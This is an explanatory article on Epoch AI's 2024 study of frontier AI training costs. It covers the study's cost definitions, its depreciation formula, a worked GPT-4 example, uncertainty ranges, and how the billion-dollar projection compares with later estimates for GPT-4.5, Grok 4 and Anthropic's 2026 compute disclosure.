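# Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of frontier AI training costs and how it held up

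## The 2024 study and what it means by the cost of training

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues, estimates what it cost to train the largest AI models that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023. The authors were from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks and forecasts advanced AI development, and Stanford University. They found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016. They projected that if this growth continued, the largest run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and only very well-funded organizations could then afford to train frontier models.

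In the study, a frontier model is one that ranked among the top ten for training computation when it was released. At a growth rate of 2.4x per year, the cost doubles every nine or ten months and increases more than 400-fold over seven years.

Both the growth rate and the billion-dollar figure refer to the amortized cost of the final training run. For GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, defensible figures range from $40 million to $800 million, depending on which costs they include.

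### What a training run consumes

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, known as weights. To train the model, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly wherever the output is wrong to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main stage, pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. These are graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs. A further stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses and needs less computation but more human labor. Collecting and cleaning the data before training also takes labor. Researchers measure computation in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and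 hardware use in chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour).

The final training run, the computation that produces the released model, is only part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that extensive tuning of GPT-4 at full size was not feasible, so its developers trained smaller models by the same method, with a thousand to ten thousand times less compute, and extrapolated from those. Runs that small are individually cheap, but larger experiments, failed attempts and the researchers' pay are expensive. One of the main reasons published cost figures for the same model disagree is that some include these expenses and others do not.

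Developers rarely publish the figures that would settle such disagreements. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they publish about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the least disclosed subjects. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, gave a compute figure in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but none in 2025. Some of the fall in the average may come from new scoring criteria and newly added companies, though Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all lost points.

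Outsiders can still estimate the cost, because papers, press releases and news reports often include the type of chip, the number of chips or the length of the training run. They can use these details to work out the chip-hours, then multiply by a price. Definitions of training cost differ mostly in the price they use.

### Four costs of one model

The table lists the four measures and their values for GPT-4. The cloud-price figure comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The other figures come from Cottier and colleagues.

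| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | The share of the hardware's value that the final run used up, plus energy | $40 million |
| Cloud-price cost | The final run's chip-hours multiplied by the price of renting the chips | $78 million |
| Acquisition cost | The full price of buying the chips, servers and networking equipment the run needs | $800 million |
| Development cost | Computing for experiments as well as the final run, plus research staff | $90 million of amortized hardware, with energy and staff on top |

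The chips that trained GPT-4 could train another model or serve customers after the run ended, so it makes sense to charge the run only for the value the hardware lost during it. Hardware loses value mainly because better chips keep coming onto the market. By this measure, called amortized cost, the run used up about a twentieth of the value of an $800 million cluster. Amortized cost is the right measure for a company that keeps its machines busy for years and wants to know whether a model pays for itself. Cottier and colleagues prefer it for frontier models, partly because one can check its components (chips, the rest of the server, networking, energy) separately.

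Acquisition cost is a better guide than amortized cost to who can enter the business, because somebody has to find the money before the run starts and bear the loss if the model disappoints. GPT-4's acquisition cost was about twenty times its amortized cost. At that ratio, a run with an amortized cost of $1 billion would need about $20 billion of hardware. The ratio depends on when the run takes place and how long it lasts, and Cottier and colleagues found that it ranged from ten to a hundred. Their inference about well-funded organizations is therefore, if anything, stronger than the billion-dollar figure alone would imply. Stanford HAI judged that rising costs had already shut universities out of building leading models of their own.

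Cloud-price cost is roughly what an outsider would pay to rent the same chips for the same hours, including energy and the provider's profit. It is simple to calculate, but it overstates the expense for developers who own their hardware or have a private deal with a provider, as most frontier developers do. Across the models in the study, the cloud figures were on average about twice the amortized ones, and the gap for GPT-4 is typical.

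Google's Gemini Ultra, from late 2023, is an unusual case. Stanford HAI put its training cost at $191 million at cloud prices, well over twice its figure for GPT-4, while Cottier and colleagues put its amortized cost at $30 million, less than GPT-4's. The amortized figure is lower because Google makes its own TPUs, and so avoids the markup that GPU buyers pay, and because the study's depreciation model had already written off more than half their value before the training began.

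The rental figure also understates what a renter has to commit, though renting does lower the barrier to entry. *Report on frontier model training*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the rental cost of GPT-4's final run at about $60 million, but only for a customer willing to sign up for much longer than the run itself. That customer's total bill would be larger, and they would have to find a use for the remaining months.

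Development cost is the right measure for a funder or government that wants to know how much it costs to produce a model, from the first experiments to publication. Including the experiments raises GPT-4's amortized hardware cost to $90 million, more than double the figure for the final run. Hardware made up between 47% and 64% of the total in the four models with a development cost estimate, which would put GPT-4's total at roughly $140 million to $190 million.

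That range helps in interpreting the one figure that has come from OpenAI itself. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put GPT-4's training cost at over $100 million, according to Stanford HAI. This would contradict the $40 million estimate if Altman meant the amortized cost of the final run, but it is consistent with that estimate if he included experiments and staff. Stanford HAI's account does not specify what he included, so his remark is weak evidence for or against any of the estimates.

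*Report on frontier model training* started from public information on spending and investment and concluded that GPT-4 cost half a billion dollars in total. That is about three times the estimate of development cost, though the two figures measure nearly the same thing. A total based on company spending tends to include purchases for other projects, whereas an estimate built from components leaves out any component not listed. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge two omissions that could be significant, the data center around the training cluster and the acquisition of training data. The true cost may well lie between the two estimates, but OpenAI has not published the accounts that would show where.

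### Where the study came from

Cottier had addressed the question before in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which covered 124 systems published between 2009 and mid-2022. It counted only the hardware cost of the final training run, excluding energy and networking. Cottier found that this cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1x, across all systems. For large systems, those well above the general trend in training compute, it grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6x. Cottier concluded that spending on the most expensive runs was growing more slowly than spending across the field.

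The 2024 study estimated that training costs grew 2.4x per year, compared with the 2023 estimate of 1.6x for large systems. Over four years, the new rate multiplies cost by 33 and the old one by between six and seven. The 2023 estimate rested on only 25 data points, and its 90% interval of 0.1 to 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, or roughly 1.3x to 2.5x, just includes the new rate. Still, the old trend line projected that a large system would cost $80 million by the beginning of 2030, and GPT-4 had reached half of that in 2023.

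Two changes probably explain most of the difference. The later data run to the end of 2023, so they include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The rule for selecting large systems also changed. In 2023 Cottier selected outliers above the compute trend, and some early outliers, especially the Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, were so extreme that they made later systems look modest. When Cottier and colleagues tried selecting models by their distance from the trend, they again got a flatter line than with the ten largest models at each date. They considered the flatness an artifact because the rule excludes many earlier models that were at the frontier when they were released.

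About two months before the study appeared, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Fortune (2024) that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because compute requirements grew fourfold while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. The study's estimate of 2.4x a year is lower than Sevilla's figure but higher than the one Epoch had published for large systems the year before.

The models come from a database that Epoch maintains. It includes a model if the model advanced the state of the art on a recognized benchmark, has at least 1,000 citations, reached a million monthly users, or has comparable historical importance. At the time of the first version, the database held 796 models, of which 276 fell within the study's dates and had an estimate of training compute. The frontier models are a subset of those 276.

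The study is connected to Stanford through the AI Index. The Index's 2023 edition was among the first publications to estimate what large models cost to train, and Cottier and Rahman led a more thorough attempt for the 2024 edition, based on cloud rental prices. The 2024 edition estimated that training the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cost about $900, and that training RoBERTa Large, a leading language model of 2019, cost about $160,000. The study reused the cloud-price estimates and added the amortized and development costs. The AI Index funded the study with a grant, and two of its authors, Nestor Maslej and Loredana Fattorini, work on the Index at Stanford. The Index's cloud figures don't independently confirm the study's, because they are the same estimates from largely the same people.

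The paper has two versions. The first, from May 2024, has five authors, covers 45 frontier models, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x for the growth rate of 2.4x. The February 2025 revision adds a sixth author, covers 41 frontier models, and keeps the same central rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. The range is narrower because the confidence level is lower, not because the estimate became more precise. Converting the first version's interval to 90% gives almost exactly the revised numbers. Readers are likely to see both sets of figures because Epoch's own summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, still uses those from the first version.

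## How the study priced past runs and projected a billion-dollar one

Cottier and colleagues compiled a database of 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip from 2015 to 2023, and used it to price past training runs. They estimated a run's chip type or chip-hours when public reports did not give them.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Large models are trained on clusters of servers, which contain GPUs, ordinary processors and memory, and are joined by networking equipment. Where Epoch had only the price of a single GPU, it multiplied that price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server. It got this factor by comparing the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server with the price of eight separate GPUs for three generations of chip, which gave ratios from 1.54 to 1.69. It then multiplied by 1.23 for networking, because the links between servers make up about 19% of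 the cost of a whole cluster in one of Nvidia's reference designs. The result is the acquisition cost per chip.

The next step is to work out how much of that value remained when training began. The amount of computing that a dollar buys had been growing by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. The authors assumed that the value of an existing chip falls at the same rate, which means a loss of about 28% each year:

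Value per chip at the start = acquisition cost per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

For GPUs, the clock starts 90 days after the chip first went on the market, to allow for delivery. The amortized cost of the run is the further value that the chips lose while it lasts:

Amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the middle term is the number of chip-years. The last term is about 0.32, so each chip-year costs 32% of the chip's starting value. The figure is 32% rather than 28% because the formula replaces a curve with a straight line. Cottier and colleagues accepted this error because it let them work from chip-hours alone, which are easier to establish than the number of chips and the run's length separately. The overstatement is only four percentage points for a year-long run,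 and it is smaller for most runs because they are much shorter.

Epoch AI estimated the last cost, energy, by multiplying chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the average share of that power it draws (75% for GPUs, 43% for TPUs), an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the average industrial price of electricity. Across the frontier models, energy averaged 9% of the total cost, and the chips themselves made up 44%.

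### GPT-4 as a worked example

The following calculation is illustrative. It uses rounded public figures and does not reproduce the study's own calculation. Unconfirmed reports say GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, published by Epoch AI, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. Training ended in August 2022, so it would have begun around May.

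| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $800 million ÷ 25,000 chips | $32,000 |
| Age of the hardware | August 2020 to May 2022 | 1.75 years |
| Value per chip at the start | $32,000 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | $18,200 |
| Chip-hours | 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours | 57 million |
| Chip-years | 57 million ÷ 8,760 | 6,500 |
| Amortized hardware cost | $18,200 × 6,500 × 0.32 | $38 million |

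If energy had its average share of 9%, it would add nearly $4 million, for a total of about $42 million. The study's rounded figure is $40 million.

The inputs are reasonably consistent with each other. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, and adding the server and network brings that to about $31,000, close to the $32,000 in the table. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Over 57 million chip-hours, that works out to about a third of the A100's peak speed, within the 30% to 50% that large training runs typically achieve. This shows only that the numbers are consistent, because Epoch AI derived the FLOP figure from the same reported hardware and duration.

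The table also shows why GPT-4's amortized cost is so much smaller than its acquisition cost. By the formula, the $800 million cluster had lost about $345 million of its value before training began, and none of that loss counts toward GPT-4. This is fair if OpenAI owned the chips throughout and used them for other work. If OpenAI bought them later at close to the original price, the formula leaves out value that OpenAI had just paid for. The study's price data suggest this could matter. The A100 still cost $12,500 in 2022, only 17% less than in 2020, whereas the formula would have cut its value nearly in half.

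Slower depreciation would affect the run's cost in two ways that partly cancel, because the chips would be worth more at the start but lose less value during the run. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, their cost estimates fell by 15% on average. Raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. Neither change had a significant effect on the growth rate.

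### Pricing chips that Google never sold

This method needs a purchase price, which Google's TPUs lack because Google uses them itself and rents some out but does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues therefore made a low and a high estimate and took a value in between.

The low estimate starts from the cost of manufacturing Nvidia's H100 GPU with its share of the server, about $8,665. It scales this by the TPU's performance relative to the H100, then adjusts for date, since computing power was more expensive in earlier years. The TPU v4 of 2021 had 28% of the H100's performance and a date adjustment of 1.48, which gives roughly $3,600. Removing the server's share leaves about $2,200 for the chip. This is probably too low, because it ignores Google's spending on chip design and the higher unit cost of making fewer chips.

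The high estimate was the price a TPU would have sold for on the open market, judging by GPUs of similar performance. For the TPU v4, that was about $12,100. This is probably too high, because Google does not pay a markup like Nvidia's on its own chips.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than five. The study combined them with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gave about $5,200 for the TPU v4 and about $5,000 for every other generation. With the server and networking factors, a TPU v4 in a working cluster costs roughly $10,000, a third of the figure for an A100. Much of Gemini Ultra's low estimated cost therefore depends on an average of two rough guesses.

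### How far to trust a single figure

To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI assigned a plausible range to each input, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and recalculated the cost. The 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. The interval is therefore $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4, whose central estimate is $40 million, and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, whose central estimate is $30 million. These ranges overlap too much to establish which model cost more.

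The largest sources of error are the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours, which is uncertain by a factor of about three. The chip-hours for GPT-4 may be even more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, cites GPT-4 as an example of an estimate based on secondhand reporting. Such estimates typically fall into the database's lowest confidence class, which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

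A better test is to compare the estimates with what developers say they spent, but Cottier and colleagues found only two models whose cost and computing resources were both independently known.

One was BLOOM, an openly published language model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The project had a grant of about €3 million, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy. If cost was proportional to energy use, the final run cost about $1.2 million. The study's amortized estimate was $0.8 million (the paper also gives $0.9 million) and its cloud-price estimate was $2 million, so the actual cost probably lay between them. But BLOOM's developers estimated that the whole project used the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. A 37% share would be $0.7 million to $1.9 million, which is too wide a range to favor either method strongly.

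The other was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Its training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65% too low. Cottier and colleagues suggest that either the cluster cost more per hour than its GPU count implies, or the $2,500 in the log was approximate.

Both amortized estimates were below the reported costs, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for BLOOM and 2.8 for OPT-175B. These gaps are within the stated error range. They may also reflect a difference in definition, since the hourly rate a developer quotes may be closer to a rental price. The gap is similar for GPT-3. Fortune reported that Lambda, a cloud provider, had put its training cost at over $4.6 million, while Epoch AI lists an amortized cost of $2 million. If amortized estimates run low, GPT-4's true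 figure would be higher than $40 million.

Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost over $100 million is the only check on the study's estimates at the frontier, and it is imprecise. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, someone at an MIT event asked Altman whether the cost was $100 million, and he replied only that it was higher. Even if he meant the final training run alone, an amount somewhat over $100 million would fall within the study's range, though well above its central estimate.

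Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of training data, the data center's building, staff and maintenance, and the interest on any loan that paid for the hardware. These omissions lower the estimates. They also ignored hardware failures, which seems reasonable. BLOOM's cluster of 384 chips had one or two failures a week, and even if each had permanently destroyed a chip, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average.

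### Why the growth rate is firmer

An error that affects every model's cost by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If the study had underestimated all chip prices by half, correcting them would double every cost and move the trend line up without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks over the years can distort the slope. The slope depends mainly on how fast training compute has grown, which is much better documented than prices.

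Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date for the 41 frontier models. The line rises by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which is the study's figure of 2.4x annual growth in cost. Its R-squared is 0.58, meaning that publication date accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so the trend is a poor guide to what any one model cost. For example, Epoch AI's list of large models gives a cost of $200,000 for Google's LaMDA in February 2022 and $40 million for GPT-4 thirteen months later.

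The authors then repeated the exercise in two other ways.

| Method | Growth per year | 90% interval | R-squared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x | 0.58 | 41 |
| Cloud rental prices | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x | 0.66 | 36 |
| Amortized, without TPU-trained models | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x | 0.77 | 22 |

For the cloud-price version, they matched each model to a rental price for its chip, date and likely provider. They used the price for a three-year commitment by default, because quotes they requested from providers showed that large customers could often pay well below the list price. The resulting growth rate is statistically indistinguishable from 2.4x. This supports the study's hardware pricing but doesn't test the chip-hour figures, which both methods share.

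The version without TPUs is more troubling because its growth rate is significantly higher and the points lie closer to the line. Errors in TPU prices affect only some of the models, so they can tilt the line if those models cluster in particular years. But dropping the TPU models removes nearly half the sample, including most of Google's work, and Google has been at the frontier throughout, so the 3x rate may describe developers who buy GPUs better than it describes the frontier as a whole.

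A separate Epoch AI analysis provides a check on the growth rate that doesn't use prices. It found that the number of chips in the largest training runs grew by 1.69x a year and the length of the runs by 1.53x. Together, these mean chip-hours grew by about 2.6x a year, and costs would have grown at the same rate if the price of a chip-hour had stayed constant. The data come from the same model database, so the check is not fully independent, but it suggests that the 2.4x figure isn't an artifact of the depreciation formula or the TPU estimates. Using the top three, five or twenty models per date instead of the top ten also gave similar growth rates.

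### From $40 million to a billion

The projection starts from the estimated $40 million cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, about 3.8 years before January 2027. At 2.4x a year, costs grow about 28-fold in that time, to $1.1 billion. The lower end of the interval, 2.0x, gives about $0.6 billion, and the upper end, 2.9x, gives about $2.3 billion. At the central rate, the cost passes $1 billion in November 2026.

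That range allows for uncertainty in the growth rate but not in the starting point, which is the less certain of the two. If GPT-4 cost $12 million or $160 million, the same 2.4x growth leads to roughly $0.3 billion or $4.5 billion, respectively.

Cottier and colleagues started their projection from GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data, rather than from the fitted line. The other 2023 models in Epoch AI's list cost between $2 million and $30 million, with most at $10 million or less. A cost of $10 million in late 2023, growing 2.4x a year, would reach only about $200 million at the start of 2027. Starting from the record makes sense for forecasting the next record, but it assumes that the record grows as fast as costs across the group. It seems to have grown a little more slowly in the past. The most expensive model in 2017 was AlphaGo Zero, at $600,000, and the record grew about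 2.2x a year from there to GPT-4. At that pace, it would reach about $0.8 billion in January 2027. This comparison is rough because it uses only two points, but it suggests that the central projection was not especially cautious in this respect.

The wording of the forecast changed between versions. In May 2024, Cottier and colleagues wrote that the largest training run in 2027 would cost over $1 billion. In the revision, they projected that by the start of 2027, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train. The later forecast has a more precise date and excludes models that companies train but don't announce.

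In both versions, Cottier and colleagues said that the billion-dollar run might arrive sooner than their trend implied, because their estimates could be too low. Cloud prices also suggest an earlier date, since GPT-4's cost of $78 million, growing at 2.5x a year, would pass a billion dollars around the end of 2025. Industry forecasts were earlier still. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. The study's trend gives only about $190 million for the start of 2025. Cottier and colleagues took a similar remark of Amodei's to refer to amortized cost, but if he meant a broader measure, the two forecasts differed less than they appear to.

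## What the largest training runs have cost since 2024

Since the study, Epoch AI has published two growth rates for training costs that look faster than 2.4x a year. One works out to about 2.8x and the other is 3.5x. If costs grew 3.5x a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would reach about $4.7 billion at the start of 2027, more than four times what the study projected.

### Whether growth has sped up

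The 2.8x rate comes from the title of a short Epoch AI analysis, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024). Doubling every eight months is equivalent to growing 2.8x a year, but the text under the title gives 2.4x. The analysis uses the same method as the study, with amortized costs in 2023 dollars and a list of models that begins in 2016. The title therefore looks like loose rounding, and 2.8x is in any case within the study's interval of 2.0x to 2.9x.

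It is harder to tell what the 3.5x rate covers, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives it without a starting year, a list of models or a definition of cost. The dashboard also lists two related growth rates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, based on the five largest models at each date, and the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4x a year, so the cost figure probably describes the same language models over roughly the same period.

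This is only a rough check, because the two trends start in different years and the division ignores changes in utilization (the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves). The choice of hardware trend makes little difference, since the study's older rate of 1.38x gives 3.6x. The growth in compute matters more, since Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x translates into cost growth of 2.7x to 4.0x.

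The study covered the ten largest models of any kind, including the image classifiers and game-playing programs of the 2010s. Costs have risen faster among language models since 2020. Epoch estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million in mid-2020 and GPT-4 cost $40 million less than three years later, an increase of about 2.9x a year. The highest cost for any kind of model had grown only about 2.2x a year, and the study's figure without Google's chips was 3.0x. A rate of 3.5x for recent language models is therefore compatible with the study's data and is not evidence that costs sped up after 2023. The estimates for individual models are a better test of whether they did.

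### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of renting the chips, because it had better evidence for these than for the number of FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The evidence for the cluster included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The geometric means of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million at cloud prices. The cost would be $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end.

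Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the most expensive model for which Epoch AI has published a detailed cost estimate. Epoch started from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up the training, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, or $490 million at a rental price of around $2 an hour. Epoch also got $490 million by spreading the chips' purchase price over a period based on the pace of hardware improvement, charging the run for its share, and adding the cost of electricity.

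The table compares the two models with the study's two trends, which both start from GPT-4. The billion-dollar projection comes from the amortized trend. The cloud-price trend starts at $78 million and grows 2.5x a year.

| Date | Estimated cost | Amortized trend | Cloud-price trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5: about $390 million at cloud prices | $220 million | $470 million |
| July 2025 | Grok 4: $490 million by either method | $310 million | $660 million |
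| July 2026 | Grok 4 still the largest known run | $740 million | $1.7 billion |

Grok 4's amortized cost was about 60% above the projected trend, but its cost at cloud prices was about a quarter below. In the 2024 study, cloud costs were on average twice the amortized costs, whereas Grok 4's two figures are about the same. Rental prices may have fallen closer to the cost of owning chips, or the newer method of depreciating hardware may give a higher hourly cost than the study's formula did. At the old ratio, Grok 4's amortized cost would have been about $245 million, which is below the trend. GPT-4.5 was also somewhat below the trend at cloud prices, so the evidence that costs in 2025 exceeded the projection is weak.

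The number of chip-hours is also uncertain. Epoch put Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that in 246 million chip-hours, the H100s would have had to run at 57% of their peak speed in the usual 16-bit number format, while large runs typically manage 30% to 50%. Training partly in a lower-precision format could explain the difference, because chips run faster in it. Otherwise, one of the two numbers is inaccurate. At 35% utilization, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 400 million chip-hours and cost $800 million. Epoch warns that both numbers rest largely on public statements by xAI, which are often vague. Estimates of the run's carbon emissions differ too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tons, about half of Epoch's 154,000.

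In mid-2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to chart the record cost of a training run over time, in amortized 2023 dollars. As of July 2026, the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. That is growth of 2.0x a year over 3.3 years, the bottom of the 2024 study's interval. On the study's amortized trend, the record would have reached $740 million by then, and at 3.5x a year, $2.6 billion.

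The true record may have kept rising, and it could be well above the highest known cost. Epoch can estimate a model's cost only if enough details are public, and companies have been disclosing less. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) lists 48 models with cost estimates from Epoch, the latest of which is Llama 4 Behemoth, previewed by Meta in April 2025. The leading models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, have no comparable public estimate.

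In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to a billion dollars and would come out later that year or early the next. GPT-4.5 fits that timing, since its training probably ran from May to September 2024, but the central estimate of its cost is well under half a billion dollars. In January 2025, in an essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This is compatible with the earlier remark, which was about the most expensive models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was mid-sized. Still, it was one of the best models of 2024, and it cost about as much to train as GPT-4 had.

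### Anthropic's disclosure and what 10²⁶ FLOP costs

Much firmer evidence about Anthropic came on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same statement on social media. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the statement covers post-training as well as pre-training.

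To put a price on 10²⁶ FLOP, one can use a formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The first part of the formula gives the number of chip-hours. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 80 million chip-hours, which cost $160 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu considered utilization of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3. Their utilization range is on the low side for H100s because they were pricing runs on the H800, a version for the Chinese market with slower memory and networking.

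| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $280 million | $370 million | $560 million |

A developer that uses reinforcement learning heavily will pay more than the figure in the top row. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Generating the attempts uses much less of the chips' capacity than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. If a fifth of the 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, and the rest ran at 35%, the total cost would rise from $160 million to $240 million.

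Newer hardware, by contrast, lowers costs. Epoch's dashboard shows that performance per dollar roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate purchases. If the rental price of compute fell in proportion, 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization would cost about $80 million.

These are cloud-price costs, and even the highest in the table is less than a quarter of the roughly $2.4 billion that the cloud-price trend from GPT-4 reaches in December 2026. But that trend is for the most expensive model at any given time, while Kaplan's statement is about most of one company's models. The more ordinary frontier models of 2023 are a fairer comparison. An amortized cost of $10 million in late 2023, growing 2.4x a year, becomes about $160 million at the start of 2027. A Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP comes close to that cost, although many Claude models used considerably less compute.

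The words "most" and "released" both allow for larger runs. In a comment on the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement. Nesov considered a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Fable 5, which would cost about $480 million at the assumed rate of $160 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. That nearly matches the estimate for Grok 4, but it rests on an outsider's guess, and outsiders' guesses have been too high. Nesov had thought that the Opus 4 models, a smaller line, needed the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, and halved that estimate after reading Anthropic's statement.

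The statement also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Kaplan's charts include three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2. Anthropic has not published how much compute the three models took to train. Nesov expects a still larger model from a pre-training run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, and guesses that the run will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would cost about $2.4 billion on H100s at $2 an hour, though newer chips should make it much cheaper.

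Other companies' models may not be as cheap to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that Anthropic could not see its competitors' training data but believed it trained more efficiently than they did.

### Why the cost of final runs may have lagged

Kaplan and McCandlish credit much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put scores from many tests on a single scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. Because computing is also getting cheaper, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by almost 90% in a year.

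This can't be the whole explanation, because algorithms were also improving between 2016 and 2023, when costs grew 2.4x a year. In those years, developers used the savings to train better models and still spent more on each one. For final runs to lag behind the trend now, companies must either be spending less overall or getting more from spending elsewhere.

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing 3x a year. A final training run costing $160 million would be less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter.

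Reinforcement learning is one area where spending can improve a model more than it would in pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. On Anthropic's index of overall ability, they scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the same index, while OpenAI's o3, which relied on reinforcement learning, scored 149 even though GPT-4.5 did better on pretraining loss.

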